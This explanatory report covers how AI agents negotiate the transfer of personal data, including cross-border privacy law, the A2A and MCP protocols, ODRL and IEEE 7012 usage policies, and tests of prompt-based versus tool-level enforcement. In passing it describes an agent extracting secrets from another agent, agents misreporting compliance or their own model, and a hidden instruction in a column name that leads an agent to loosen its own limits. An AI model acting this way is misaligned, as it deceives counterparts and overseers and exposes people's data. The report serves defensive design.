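The records are synthetic and the laws are simplified. Several clauses come from Kabgere's own knowledge, and the strict regime is a deliberately inexact version of China's. The game has only one pair of agents, and the data subject isn't a player. The bargaining also relies on a mediator that knows what each side values, which neither the traveller nor the insurer would willingly reveal.

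The laws in the model also never contradict each other. Each sets a minimum level of protection, so more protection never breaks one, and some lawful transfer always exists because aggregates are exempt. No law in the model requires a company to keep a file or hand it over. The simulation supports the strictest-rule default where laws differ only in how much protection they require, but it doesn't show how to handle the preservation order in the OpenAI case.

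### The strictest rule in the Berlin purchase

The table applies the strictest-rule default to the traveller's purchase, assuming the insurer is targeting people in the EU and is therefore subject to the GDPR. The table's five dimensions come from Kabgere.

| Dimension | Rules in play | What the assistant can offer |
|---|---|---|
| Detail of the data | The insurer wants everything on its list; the GDPR and the assistant's instructions limit the data to what the task needs | Date of birth, medication list and country of residence; no appointments and nothing about the partner |
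| Legal basis | The GDPR requires explicit consent, or another special ground, for health data | The medication list only after the traveller has explicitly agreed |
| Transfer mechanism | The GDPR needs a ground for sending data to India and on to the United States; India's 2011 rules require equal protection at the next recipient | A transfer limited to what the contract needs, with onward transfer only if the insurer meets both sets of conditions |
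| Retention | The insurer keeps files for seven years; the GDPR allows no longer than necessary | Deletion after the trip, once the deadline for claims has passed |
| Purpose | The insurer wants to price the policy; nobody has yet ruled out other uses | Pricing and running this policy only, including by the underwriter |

This offer doesn't follow from any single country's law, and the assistant can make it without ranking Germany's law above India's. The traveller has said nothing about data so far, so the assistant also needs their agreement on the medication list. If the insurer accepts, the agents can still bargain over details that all the rules leave open. If it refuses, the assistant can look for another insurer.

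The transfer row doesn't fit a simple scale. In Kabgere's model, a security assessment ranks above standard contract clauses, so a company with the assessment automatically satisfies a law that requires only the clauses. But a Chinese security assessment isn't one of the safeguards the GDPR recognises. When two laws require different things, rather than different amounts of the same thing, the assistant has to satisfy each law separately. That can take much longer than choosing the higher level, and an assistant that met the insurer a minute ago may not be able to do it.

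If the insurer asks about a heart condition that appears only in the traveller's appointments, the assistant should disclose the condition itself, provided the traveller agrees. The default doesn't justify hiding it, because the strictest rule limits the data to what the task needs, and the task is to get a valid policy.

### Where the strictest rule gives no answer

Suppose Indian law required the insurer to keep the medication list for at least seven years, while the GDPR required deletion after one. No retention period would satisfy both. An assistant that automatically chose the most protective figure would pick one year, and the insurer would break Indian law without either agent detecting the conflict. Before applying the default, the assistant therefore has to run the intersection test, which checks whether any value satisfies every rule.

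If no value satisfies both laws, the assistant can withhold the list of drugs and ask whether a doctor's letter that doesn't name them would do. This only works before the insurer has the list. The GDPR lets a company keep data that it must keep by law, but only if the duty comes from EU or member-state law, so an Indian duty wouldn't normally qualify. If the insurer already has the list, the choice between the laws belongs to its lawyers or a court. In the meantime, the assistant can stop sending data and report the conflict, but it shouldn't advise the insurer to break whichever law seems less protective.

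A subtler failure occurs when "strictest" can mean either disclosing less or recording more. The American rule on state health laws treats a law that restricts disclosure as more stringent. But for recordkeeping and lists of past disclosures, according to eCFR, the more stringent law is the one that requires longer retention or more detail. A longer record of who has seen a file helps the patient discover misuse. So a protective default might delete the medication list after a year and keep the log of its recipients for six, while an agent that always treats shorter retention as stricter would delete both.

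Which rule is more protective can also depend on whose interests are counted. In the American sense, a law is more stringent if it gives patients more access to their own records. But if the traveller asks a couples' counsellor for the full notes, releasing them serves the traveller's right of access at the expense of the partner's privacy. The counsellor can perhaps release only the traveller's part, but where the two people's remarks are inseparable, the strictest-rule default doesn't settle whose interest should give way.

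### Whether the most restrictive state ends up governing everyone

A common objection to the strictest-rule default is that it lets the most restrictive country set the rules for everyone. If one country's parliament passed a severe law, agents worldwide would apply it to people who never voted for it.

The default compares only the rules that apply to a particular exchange, so it doesn't go that far. China's law, for example, doesn't apply to the Berlin purchase. In one of Kabgere's scenarios, half of an Indian company's records are about EU residents, but the company doesn't target the EU, so the GDPR adds no requirements. The American rule is similarly limited, since it lets a stricter state law remain in force despite federal law but doesn't extend that state law to patients in other states.

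Sometimes one strict law does cover everyone in a file. Kabgere tested a sender in the region with the strictest law, with half of the records about Europeans and Californians. Even the ideal version reached a value of only 4.79, the same as a run elsewhere in the paper that shared only aggregates. A sender established in the EU got the same result. These laws cover data that a company handles on their territory or through its establishment there, whoever the data is about, so any default that obeys the law would run into the same limit.

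The objection is stronger when the agent doesn't know where people live. In the simulation, 30 per cent of people live in the EU, so if a record has no residence tag and the tolerance is 0.02, the agent has to treat it as though European law might apply and share only aggregates. An agent that knows little about the people in its files will therefore apply the strictest plausible law to nearly all of them. It can often avoid this by getting one easily obtained fact, such as the country the traveller is in.

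The objection is also right that permissions can have a purpose. India's exemption for data about foreigners handled under foreign contracts helps its outsourcing industry compete, and a default that always prefers the stricter rule can cancel that benefit whenever European law also applies. The American regulation deals with this problem through exceptions. It leaves state laws on reporting disease, injury or child abuse in force even when they require disclosures it would otherwise prevent. An agent's builder could list similar exceptions, but two countries would have to agree on the list before it could bind agents on both sides.

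A government could still exploit the default by presenting a ban on exporting data as protection, when its aim is to keep the files within reach of its own police. An agent that reads only the text of the ban would rank it as the most protective rule, even though a dissident whose medical records are stored in that country may be safer if the records are sent abroad. The default doesn't favor laws that force someone to hand over data, because disclosure never counts as the stricter choice.

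## What agent protocols say about personal data

The assistant now needs a way to send the insurer's agent its offer, which sets limits on purpose, retention and onward transfer. Agents from different companies increasingly communicate through agent protocols, which are published standards for how agents find, identify and message each other or reach tools. The main protocols let the assistant deliver a medication list securely, but give it almost no standard way to state what the insurer may do with the list afterwards.

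### The main protocols in late 2026

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024, connects an agent to tools and data sources such as a calendar or a customer database. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) announced the July 2026 revision, which tightened authorization and made the protocol stateless, so a server no longer has to store information from earlier requests.

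The Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A) connects agents to each other. Google launched it in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, on 23 June 2025 (Surapaneni, Segal and Vakoc, *Google Cloud donates A2A to Linux Foundation*, 2025). Some later accounts date the donation to 2026, perhaps confusing it with A2A's move on 17 August 2026 to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body within the Linux Foundation that also hosts MCP. Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) dates the first stable version, 1.0, to March 2026, and AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* dates version 1.0.1 to May. More than 150 organisations back the protocol. Huawei uses it to connect its phone assistant to the agents inside apps, and WeChat is adopting it so that an assistant can start messages and calls.

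IBM's Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) merged into A2A in August 2025, though some comparisons still list it separately. The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) routes messages between agents without a central registry. It relies on decentralised identifiers, which an agent's owner controls with cryptographic keys. An agent can use such an identifier to check that it is dealing with the same insurer as before, but not to find out how that insurer handles personal data.

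Google Cloud and PayPal are working on the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which runs beside A2A and handles payment authorisation using mandates, which are signed records of what the user has authorised. In the version Google launched in September 2025, an intent mandate records conditions such as a price limit, and a cart mandate records the exact purchase. OpenAI and Stripe published a rival that month, the Agentic Commerce Protocol (also abbreviated ACP), which gives the seller a payment token limited by seller, amount and time. Either design could enforce the traveller's 180-euro limit. However, a mandate is evidence only of what the traveller agreed to pay, so it doesn't establish what the insurer may do with the medication list.

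### The Berlin purchase over A2A

If both sides used A2A, the purchase would go roughly like this:

1. The assistant downloads the insurer's Agent Card, a file that describes the agent, from a fixed address on the insurer's website.
2. It picks a connection method from the card, obtains any credentials it needs, and sends a message asking for a quote.
3. The insurer's agent opens a task with its own ID. It soon changes the task's status to "input required" and attaches its list of wanted data.
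4. The assistant reads the traveller's calendar and health app, probably through MCP, decides what to disclose, and replies under the same task ID.
5. The insurer's agent queries its own databases and passes the file to the American underwriter's agent.
6. It returns the quote as an artifact, A2A's term for the output of a task, and marks the task as completed.

The assistant cannot see any of step 5 because A2A treats every agent as opaque. A client gets a card, a task ID and a series of statuses, but not the other agent's tools, memory or plans. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, presents this opacity as the main difference from MCP. Opacity protects the insurer's trade secrets and makes it easy to connect unfamiliar systems, but it also hides the onward transfer that European law regulates.

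The A2A Protocol Working Group's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* allows no further messages to a completed task and provides no standard operation for deleting a task. If the traveller wants the file erased after the trip, the assistant has to open a new task and ask in ordinary words. The insurer's agent also decides which messages to keep in the task's history, and clients must not rely on it keeping them, so a promise to delete the medication list could be missing from the record.

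### The Agent Card, field by field

The assistant's first chance to learn about the insurer is the Agent Card. Version 1.0 defines 14 fields at the top level.

| Field | Required? | Contents | Use in the Berlin purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and description | Yes | What the agent is for | Shows that it sells travel insurance |
| Provider | No | Organisation's name and website | Identifies the insurer, but not where it is established |
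| Version | Yes | The agent's version number | Reveals that the agent has changed, but not whether its data practices have |
| Supported interfaces | Yes | Web addresses, connection methods and protocol versions | Where to send messages; the country of the servers is missing |
| Capabilities | Yes | Optional features, including extensions | An extension could add privacy terms |
| Security schemes and security requirements | No | Accepted login methods and the permissions a client needs | How the assistant identifies itself |
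| Default input and output modes (two fields) | Yes | File formats | Shows that the agent takes PDFs, but not that it wants a passport number |
| Skills | Yes | Tasks the agent can do, with tags and examples | May mention medical questions in free text |
| Signatures | No | Cryptographic signatures over the card | Reveals tampering |
| Documentation link | No | Further information | Could lead to a privacy notice written for people |
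| Icon link | No | A logo | None |

The insurer's agent card lacks most of the facts the assistant needs to work out which law applies, such as where the insurer is established and whether it targets customers in the EU. It also doesn't mention the seven-year retention period or the American underwriter. An agent can offer an extended card to clients that log in, and the insurer could put customer-specific terms there, but the protocol has no standard fields for them.

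### Roosa's criticism and version 1.0

In June 2025, Steven Roosa, a privacy lawyer at Norton Rose Fulbright, complained in Data Protection Report's *The biggest AI privacy problems no one is talking about* that the card had no field for how a company would use personal information, whether it would share it, or how long it would keep it. He said a company could also lie on its card without consequence. He also worried that, because agents can discover each other while they work, a company's lawyers may have no chance to vet the recipient before data goes out. At the time, the specification ran to 9,501 words, and its only advice on privacy was a closing line about obeying the law and minimising transfers of sensitive data.

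Version 1.0 of the A2A specification now requires agents to comply with data protection law. It also recommends that they let users request deletion, adopt retention policies and log little personal information. But these are instructions to developers, and A2A messages have no standard field for a retention period or a purpose. The deletion advice mentions users but not the partner agent. Version 1.0 also drops the earlier advice to minimise the transfer of sensitive data, and mentions minimising only in connection with logs.

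The card still has no privacy fields, but version 1.0 specifies how to sign a card and check the signature. This helps against shadowing, an attack in which a fake card copies a trusted one but changes the address. In the second part of the guide, Ghumare warns that a client can't tell from a valid signature whether to trust the organisation behind the key. An insurer, for example, can sign a false statement. But a signed false statement is better evidence for a regulator than an unsigned one, so signatures would make any privacy fields added to the card more useful.

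Extensions could fill the gap. A2A Project's *Extensions*, the official guide, suggests one that would add structured data about an agent's GDPR compliance to its card. By June 2026, there were four official example extensions: Secure Passport, Timestamp, Traceability and Agent Gateway Protocol. Judging by their names, they deal with identity, time, tracing and routing, not the use of personal data.

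An extension would also work better for the insurer than for the assistant. The insurer's agent publishes the card, so it can require clients to use an extension and reject those that don't. The assistant, as a client, can only request one, and the insurer's agent may ignore the request. An assistant that wants privacy terms in a standard form therefore has to check that the insurer's agent supports the extension before sending any data.

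### What authentication and access scopes leave open

Authentication protects personal data by establishing who is at the other end of a connection, and access scopes protect it by limiting what that party can reach. Suppose the traveller lets the insurer's agent read the health app through OAuth, a standard for giving software limited access without sharing a password. A good scope would cover the medication list but not the appointments, and the permission might expire after five minutes.

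By the time the permission expires, though, the insurer has a copy of the list. The scope doesn't control how long the insurer keeps that copy, or whether it uses the list for advertising as well as pricing the policy. Nor does the scope stop the insurer from combining the list with pharmacy data it bought elsewhere, which could reveal a diagnosis the traveller never disclosed. Once the list is in India, a permission to read the health app doesn't control whether the underwriter gets it too.

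Limits on what data may be used for are particularly hard to enforce over A2A because a request has no field for its purpose. AGNTCY, which builds identity tools for agents, points out that an agent's card lists its skills but a message doesn't name the skill it is meant to invoke. The recipient works that out from the text. Software that checks messages between the two companies can detect that the assistant sent a medication list, but the message has no standard label, such as "pricing this policy", to compare with a rule.

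A2A lets an agent pause a task with the status "auth required" when it needs a credential or a person's approval. If the agent receiving the request is working for another agent, it can pause its own task and pass the request up until it reaches someone who can decide. The working draft of the next specification states that the protocol doesn't define what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. It also states that an agent may not assume one approval covers later messages on the same task. That caution is sensible, but the insurer and the assistant could still interpret the same approval differently.

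MCP has a similar limit. Its authorization rules govern access to tools and data in relationships that may span several systems and organisations (Tabata, 2026, *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*). Permission to fetch a record is again separate from the terms on which the recipient may use it.

### A proposal to add consent to A2A

Louck, Stulman and Dvir (2025), in *Proposal for Improving Google A2A Protocol*, suggested seven changes for sensitive data:

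- access tokens that expire after between 30 seconds and five minutes;
- strong authentication of the customer, for example by text message or fingerprint;
- narrower scopes, such as one payment to one hotel;
- explicit consent that names the data, purpose and recipient;
- direct transfer from the user to the company, bypassing the agents in between;
- one approval for a group of related payments, so that people don't tire of repeated requests;
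- support for payment rules such as the EU's.

One proposal gives the example of a holiday booking in which an agent gets access to the user's whole calendar, including medical appointments. Under the proposal, the agent would first ask permission to share only the dates when the user is free. A new task status, "user consent required", would stop the task until the user agreed.

In the only experiment in the July 2025 version of the paper, Louck and colleagues told one agent to keep some information private and built a second agent to extract it. The second agent succeeded without advanced techniques. They report no success rate and didn't repeat the attack with their changes in place, so the experiment illustrates the problem but is not evidence that the seven changes solve it. Several of the changes wouldn't affect this kind of attack. For example, a short-lived token doesn't help if the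 agent reveals the secret in a message.

The consent status is the most relevant change for the Berlin purchase, but the A2A Project doesn't allow extensions to create new statuses, so developers would have to change the core protocol or attach the extra meaning to an existing status. The insurer's agent would use the existing "auth required" status when that agent needs permission to do something, but here the assistant needs permission to disclose personal data. The assistant can leave the insurer's request waiting while it asks the traveller, but the protocol gives it no standard way to record the answer. None of the seven changes would limit how long the insurer keeps the file.

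### The Delft threat analysis

Elshout (2026), in *Privacy Threats in MCP and A2A*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, looked for privacy problems that come from the protocols themselves. It used LINDDUN, a method that checks each movement of data in a system against seven kinds of privacy threat, such as linking records to one another or keeping people unaware of what happens to their data. The test case was a payment-fraud check in which three agents exchange a cardholder's data across two organisational boundaries. The analysis found 54 threats in 18 data flows and described eight in detail. Elshout attributes four of the eight to the design of the protocols:

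- MCP's sessions link all of an agent's tool calls to the same person.
- MCP delivers full responses from several databases to one agent, which ends up with a more sensitive profile than any single database held.
- A2A leaves a record of each task on both sides, and neither side can erase the other's.
- A2A passes the full assessment record to the receiving agent by default, with no built-in way to restrict it.

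The July revision of MCP partly addresses the first of these threats. According to noze's *MCP 2026-07-28*, the revision removed the session ID that accompanied each request, five weeks after Elshout defended the thesis. A server can still link requests that use the same account, but the protocol no longer supplies an identifier for linking them. The third threat is consistent with A2A's lack of an operation for deleting a task, although A2A doesn't require either side to keep a task's record forever.

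The fourth seems overstated for version 1.0. The context that A2A attaches to a message is only an identifier that groups related tasks, and the sender chooses what else to include. An assistant can send a date of birth without the rest of the traveller's file. Elshout is right that the protocol doesn't stop it from sending everything, and agents in tests often send more than they need to. But the fault is in the agent, even though A2A fails to prevent it, so a developer can fix it without waiting for a new standard.

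Seven experts, all from Avanade, the technology company where Elshout was an intern, confirmed in interviews that all eight threats were realistic. They judged plausibility, so the interviews don't show how often the threats occur. The most useful finding for agent builders is probably that severity depended less on which protocol was used than on whether data passed between organisations. Elshout also found that the cardholder had no role in a process that directly concerned them, just as the partner has none in the Berlin purchase.

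### A comparison that measures something else

*Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) compares MCP, A2A, IBM's ACP, ANP and ERC-8004, a draft standard for public registries of agents on the Ethereum blockchain. It assesses whether each protocol would let a group of agents govern itself, using six criteria: membership, structured debate, voting, preserving minority views, escalation to a human, and a tamper-evident record. Each criterion was worth two points for full support and one for partial support, for a maximum of 12. ACP and ERC-8004 scored 2, MCP and A2A scored 1, and ANP scored 0.

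These scores don't measure privacy. A protocol could score 12 and still have no way to state a retention period, and a feature that earns a point sometimes conflicts with privacy. ERC-8004 earned its point for record-keeping because a blockchain preserves a complete history, which is a drawback if that history includes personal data that someone has a right to erase.

Kang and Diponegoro found that none of the five protocols defines a way to escalate a decision to a human, which matters for privacy conflicts. By their definition, a protocol must specify both a mechanism and conditions for using it, such as a level of risk. A2A specifies no such conditions, but its "auth required" status is a mechanism, and the specification gives human approval of a destructive action as an example of its use. A2A therefore arguably deserved "partial" under their grading rules. An assistant's builder can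 use A2A to send a request for approval, but has to decide when the assistant should ask.

### Whether policy belongs in another layer

A2A leaves policy out by design. Its specification leaves authorization boundaries to each agent's own model, and AGNTCY calls the division deliberate. The same reasoning extends to privacy. A messaging standard should deliver messages, and companies can add rules that suit their industry and country. Hospitals send medical records over ordinary encrypted web connections without expecting the connection to enforce a retention period. Laws also change faster than protocols can. A mandatory field based on India's current rules would need revising in May 2027, and more than 150 organisations, some of them competitors, would have to agree on the revision.

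This is a good argument against making A2A enforce privacy law, but a much weaker one against a shared vocabulary. A hospital usually has a contract with the recipient before it sends anything, but the assistant has no contract with the insurer. If every insurer invents its own format for describing retention and onward sharing, the assistant must interpret each one separately, and the two agents may use the same word for different things.

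A2A lets agents use any login method and provides standard fields on the card for declaring it, so a stranger's software can read it. The same approach would suit privacy. An optional extension could add fields for purpose, retention period, storage countries and onward recipients, without requiring any particular value. Companies could still lie, as Roosa objected, and the recipient would still need systems that carry out what the card declares.

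The argument also depends on somebody building the other layer. Google and PayPal built one for payments because merchants and banks have an interest in proving that a customer authorised a charge. An insurer that benefits from keeping data for seven years has less reason to publish its retention period in a form that an assistant can compare with competitors' terms. Regulators or large buyers may have to ask for it. Until then, the assistant has to request the insurer's terms in an ordinary message, ask for the reply as an artifact so that it forms part of the task's output, and keep its own copy.

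## Agreeing on terms that software can check

If the assistant writes "please delete the list after the trip" in an ordinary message, somebody at the insurer still has to turn that sentence into a deletion date in a database. A usage policy states what a recipient may, must or must not do with data, in a form that software can read. A well-established language for writing these policies is the Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL), which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a web standards body, adopted in 2018.

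### A policy for the medication list

W3C's *ODRL Information Model 2.2* (2018) uses the same three kinds of rule as deontic logic: permissions, prohibitions and obligations (which it calls duties). Constraints limit a rule, for example to a purpose or a date. The policy below covers the traveller's medication list. It uses short names instead of the web addresses that ODRL uses as identifiers.

```
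{
  "@type": "Offer",
  "profile": "travel-insurance-terms",
  "conflict": "prohibit",
  "assigner": "traveller",
  "assignee": "insurer",
  "target": "medication-list",
  "permission": [{
    "action": "use",
    "constraint": [{
      "leftOperand": "purpose",
      "operator": "eq",
      "rightOperand": "price-and-run-this-policy"
    }]
  }],
  "prohibition": [{ "action": "distribute" }],
  "obligation": [{
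    "action": "delete",
    "constraint": [{
      "leftOperand": "dateTime",
      "operator": "lteq",
      "rightOperand": "2027-12-31"
    }]
  }]
}
```

The insurer may use the list to price and run this insurance policy, may not pass it on, and must delete it by the end of 2027. These terms are an offer, which grants the insurer no rights until it accepts and the agents reissue the same rules as an agreement between the two parties.

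ODRL treats distributing a file as one way of using it, so this policy both permits and forbids distribution. By default, a conflict like that voids the entire policy. Setting the "conflict" line to "prohibit" makes the prohibition override the permission instead, much like deny-overrides in XACML. To let the American underwriter see the list, the assistant then has to write an exception into the prohibition, because the prohibition would override any second permission it added. If the insurer's own policy gave priority to permissions and the agents merged the two policies, any conflict between the rules would void the merged policy, including the duty to delete.

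ODRL treats a duty placed inside a permission as a condition for using that permission, so a strict program would require the insurer to delete the list before reading it. The example avoids this by making deletion an obligation of the whole policy. A policy can also set a consequence for failing to perform a duty. In one of W3C's examples, a party that fails to delete a document must pay 10 euros to a charity and must still delete the document.

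ODRL sets out how to structure a policy, but its core defines only two actions, use and transfer. Other terms come from a common vocabulary or from a profile, which is a list of extra terms for a particular industry or community. The Data Privacy Vocabulary (DPV), also associated with W3C, can supply many of the missing terms. It covers purposes, types of personal data and kinds of processing, and is based on laws such as the GDPR. The purpose in the example is an invented label, and the insurer's software would be more likely to recognise a DPV term.

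### IEEE 7012, where the individual proposes the terms

Online, the company normally writes the terms and the customer clicks "agree". IEEE 7012, a standard from the international engineering association IEEE (2026), reverses this by letting a person's agent propose a privacy contract to a company's agent. Under the standard, nicknamed MyTerms, the agents choose a finished contract from a neutral non-profit's public list, much as artists choose a Creative Commons licence, so they don't bargain over clauses.

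IEEE includes some sample contracts. SD-BASE lets the company deliver the service without analytics, tracking or profiling. SD-BASE-A allows analytics, SD-BASE-AT adds tracking, and SD-BASE-ATP adds profiling. If the traveller prefers SD-BASE but would accept SD-BASE-AT, the exchange goes like this:

1. Before sending any data, the assistant checks that the insurer's agent supports the standard and proposes SD-BASE.
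2. The insurer's agent accepts, refuses, or names one alternative from the list.
3. The assistant accepts SD-BASE-A or SD-BASE-AT, but ends the exchange if the insurer wants profiling.
4. If they agree, both agents sign and each side keeps an identical copy. If they don't, the assistant records the refusal, its date and time, and the company that refused.

The limit of one counter-offer gives the insurer a reason not to ask for too much, since it can't try again with less.

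These contracts would settle only part of the Berlin dispute. They require the company to delete personal data when the agreement ends, unless national regulations override this, so the company couldn't keep data for seven years just because that is its usual practice. But they don't specify exactly which data a service needs, so the agents would still disagree about the appointments. None of the sample contracts for services lets a company share an identifiable file with a third party, so the insurer could sign one only if the underwriter counts as working on its behalf. Each contract also has exactly two parties, so the partner would need a separate one.

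### What happened to P3P

Long before AI agents, W3C tried to make privacy terms machine-readable with its Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), a 2002 standard format for websites' privacy policies. *The Role of Privacy Advocates and Data Protection Authorities in the Design* (Cranor, 2002) explained that browsers could fetch these policies automatically and use them to decide which cookies to block. Users chose in advance which uses of their data to accept, and the browser warned them when a site's policy conflicted with those choices.

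*P3P Deployment on Websites* found P3P policies on 10 per cent of the sites in the top 20 results of typical searches, and on 21 per cent for shopping searches. In a sample of more than 5,000 sites, adoption rose between 2003 and 2006. But W3C stopped work on P3P in 2007, and its legal counsel, Rigo Wenning, blamed the browser makers in an interview with Out-Law News (2009). In *Experts say P3P lacks transparency*, Carson (2010) reported that only Internet Explorer had made meaningful use of the format, and that Cranor had found many websites using a common loophole to get around that browser's check.

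P3P gave websites a vocabulary but little reason to use it honestly. Most browsers ignored an accurate policy, and a site could get past the one browser that checked. Language models solve a different problem by letting an assistant read an ordinary privacy notice when a company publishes nothing else. IEEE 7012 improves on P3P by having the company sign a contract, which the traveller can later show to a regulator. But a company that profits from profiling can refuse to sign. The standard will probably have little effect unless the makers of popular assistants turn it on by default or regulators require companies to respond.

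### Anumati, clause by clause

A signature proves that an agent accepted some terms, but not that it read or followed them. Before writing *Anumati* (2026), Kadaboina built a system that tracked which version of a company's terms each user had accepted. The median user spent less than four seconds on the acceptance screen. An AI agent could check every clause before every action, so *Anumati* proposes a protocol that requires it to keep a record of doing so.

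The protocol attaches to A2A and MCP through their existing extension points. If the insurer's agent used it, the assistant would go through these steps:

1. The insurer's agent publishes a versioned policy, made up of separate clauses. Each clause has a permanent ID, and the insurer must issue a new ID if the meaning changes. A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the text, identifies the exact version.
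2. The assistant sends back a consent record with an entry for every clause, stating whether it understood the clause and whether it disputes it. The insurer's agent must reject a record that skips one.
3. The assistant can accept the policy in part. Each skill on the insurer's Agent Card lists the clauses that govern it, and a disputed clause blocks only those skills.
4. Before each action, the assistant records the relevant clause, its decision (permit, deny or escalate) and its reason in plain language.
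5. The assistant must consent again if the policy changes, if it starts acting for a different principal, or if its own model, tools or settings change.

In a demonstration, a marketing agent accepted a policy that prohibited using the data for behavioural profiling. It then tried to analyse a dataset for that purpose, and the protocol blocked the request before the other agent did any work. The protocol allowed a second request, for statistical analysis.

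Partial acceptance could help the traveller if the insurer linked its clauses to skills fairly. The assistant might dispute a marketing clause and lose only special offers. But the insurer decides which clauses govern which skills. If it attached the marketing clause to the skill that issues quotes, disputing the clause would block the purchase.

The protocol also mainly records the wrong party's conduct for this purchase. Step 4 tracks how the assistant uses the insurer's service, not how the insurer uses the medication list. To record the insurer's conduct, the agents would have to swap roles. The assistant would publish the policy and offer the list as a skill, and the insurer's agent would have to consent and log a reason each time it used that skill. Even then, the log wouldn't show what the insurer did with its own copy of the list.

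Kadaboina checked the design with TLC, a program that explores every state a system can reach within set limits. The limits were three policy updates, two changes to the calling agent and four recorded actions for each consent. Within them, the check proves that the design has nine properties. For example, no agent uses a skill without a consent record, a disputed clause never leads to a "permit", and an agent with outdated consent eventually consents again. The check doesn't cover longer histories, and it can't establish that a particular program follows the design or that an agent's records are true.

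Kadaboina calls the action records "proof of adherence", but they don't prove that an agent complied. A malicious agent can record that it understood a prohibition and then break it. It can also misreport which model it runs, and the other side has no way to check. Even an honest agent's stated reason is text that a language model wrote, and it may not be what produced the decision. Kadaboina acknowledges that the protocol relies on good faith, and expects companies to try it first among agents inside one organisation. The records could still be useful in a dispute, since a company that acknowledged a prohibition can't easily claim that it didn't know about it.

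### Dataspaces

Some organisations already use ODRL to exchange data through dataspaces, which are networks whose members share data under contracts that their software negotiates. One of the best known is Catena-X, in the car industry. Each member runs a program called a connector. The provider's connector lists a dataset and its policy, the consumer's connector requests the dataset, and the two record an agreement before the transfer starts.

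This process involves little negotiation, because the party that holds the data sets the terms. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Subjects, Not Authors*, tested 12 negotiations on software from the Catena-X project. When a consumer asked for broader or narrower permissions than the provider had published, the provider's connector sent back an agreement containing its own stored policy, and the consumer's connector detected the difference and refused the agreement. When the provider broadened its policy and the consumer quoted the old offer, the consumer got the new policy. This arrangement would suit the Berlin traveller, but dataspace members are organisations, not people buying insurance.

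The connector checks whether a transfer may happen, and it can stop one under way. It doesn't change the data, so a duty to anonymise a file has no effect unless some other program carries it out. The connector also can't enforce a duty to delete the data after 30 days once the data has left. Lee and Lee note that this has been tolerable because the recipient is an organisation the provider can sue. The provider can't sue an AI agent, which may also pass the data to other agents the provider has never heard of.

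Even before the data leaves, a provider that cancels an agreement has to make sure its software detects the cancellation. In Lee and Lee's tests, a program that checked for cancellation before every action stopped within 34 milliseconds, but the checks added about a second to a 50-step plan. A program that reused each result for five seconds avoided nearly all of the delay but allowed 99 more decisions after the cancellation. A program that checked only the agreement, not the separate register of cancellations, did not stop during the 30-second test.

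### A duty in a prompt and a duty in the tool

The missing program could sit between an agent's tools and its model. Lee and Lee built one and tested it on certificates of origin, trade documents that state where goods come from. Their agreement required the provider to remove the exporter, producer and recipient from each certificate before an agent received it.

They compared different ways of applying this duty. One stated the duty only in the model's prompt. Another used software to turn the duty into a filter on the tool call, which deleted the three fields from the tool's response. The protected data reached the model in all 105 cases with the prompt alone and in none of the 105 cases with the filter.

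No language model took part in that comparison. The researchers measured what the tool was about to send, and a prompt can't remove anything from a tool's response, so the 105 out of 105 follows from the design and doesn't measure how well models obey. To test that, Lee and Lee ran another 1,317 trials with nine model setups, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. With only the prompt, the models revealed protected data in 56 of 219 answers to hostile requests and 5 of 220 answers to ordinary ones. A small open-weight model produced 47 of the 56 hostile leaks, and three setups had none. With the filter, no model received or revealed the data. In 27 of the 52 leaks in a separate set of trials, the model refused the request but quoted the protected data in its refusal.

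The filter works only on named fields. Lee and Lee also tested documents where the protected data appeared in free text or a scan, or where a reader could work it out from other fields. The filter failed in all seven cases where their software could detect exposure. They don't know how common such documents are in real trade.

For the Berlin purchase, a filter like this could remove a field called "appointments" or "partner", but not the partner's name from a note about a joint appointment or a passport number from a scanned page. A doctor's letter might otherwise be a good substitute for the full medication list, but it is mostly free text and would need another kind of protection.

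### Why a label is part of the policy

A filter also has to know which fields are sensitive. In Lee and Lee's example, the agreement refers to classes of data, such as "identities", and a separate list assigns each field to a class. Moving a field to another class can therefore loosen the policy without changing any of its text.

To measure the effect, they made 90 changes to the example agreement, one at a time, and compared the results on 344,512 possible requests. Six of the changes only relabelled a field. Each of these allowed requests that the agreement had previously denied and reduced the number of fields to be anonymised from three to two. Relabelling one identity field as public, for example, allowed 80 additional requests. A checker that read only the policy's text could not detect any of the six. The experiment shows that relabelling can weaken a policy, but because the researchers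 chose the changes themselves, it doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

The assistant could make the same mistake by labelling the traveller's appointments "calendar data" instead of "health data". A policy that protected only health data would then not cover them, and anyone who reviewed the policy would see nothing wrong.

Lee and Lee conclude that an agent may draft rules and suggest labels but must never publish them. The connector enforces whatever the provider has published, so an agent that could publish would be able to loosen its own restrictions. Even a well-behaved agent might do this if an attacker hid an instruction in a column name that the agent reads while drafting. In their design, the agent has no access to the publishing system. A person approves each draft, and the approval works only once and only for that exact text. The agent can still influence the rules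 through what it drafts, and a tired reviewer may approve a bad draft.

The same principle applies to the assistant, which shouldn't both write the policy that limits its own disclosures and put it into effect. IEEE 7012 fits this principle fairly well, because people write the contracts and the traveller chooses one. The traveller or the assistant's maker would also have to control how the assistant labels data.

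### Whether two agents can read a clause the same way

Two agents that use ODRL can still use different profiles. W3C requires software that doesn't recognise a policy's profile to stop processing the policy. Stopping is safer than guessing, but it leaves the agents without an agreement. Lee and Lee ran into a similar problem when they tried to add a duty to remove a class of fields. The standard software rejected the term until they extended the profile.

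The agents could fall back on plain language and have their models translate it into ODRL. Zhong, Huang and Du (2025), in *AgentODRL*, tested this on 770 written policies. Their best system, using GPT-4.1, scored 99.9 per cent for correct grammar and 97.9 per cent for preserving the meaning, as judged by other language models. With the much smaller GPT-4.1 nano, the grammar score was 92.0 per cent, but the meaning score fell to 72.4 per cent, and to 61.5 per cent when one clause depended on another. Software that checks only the grammar would therefore miss many errors in meaning. Newer models probably do better.

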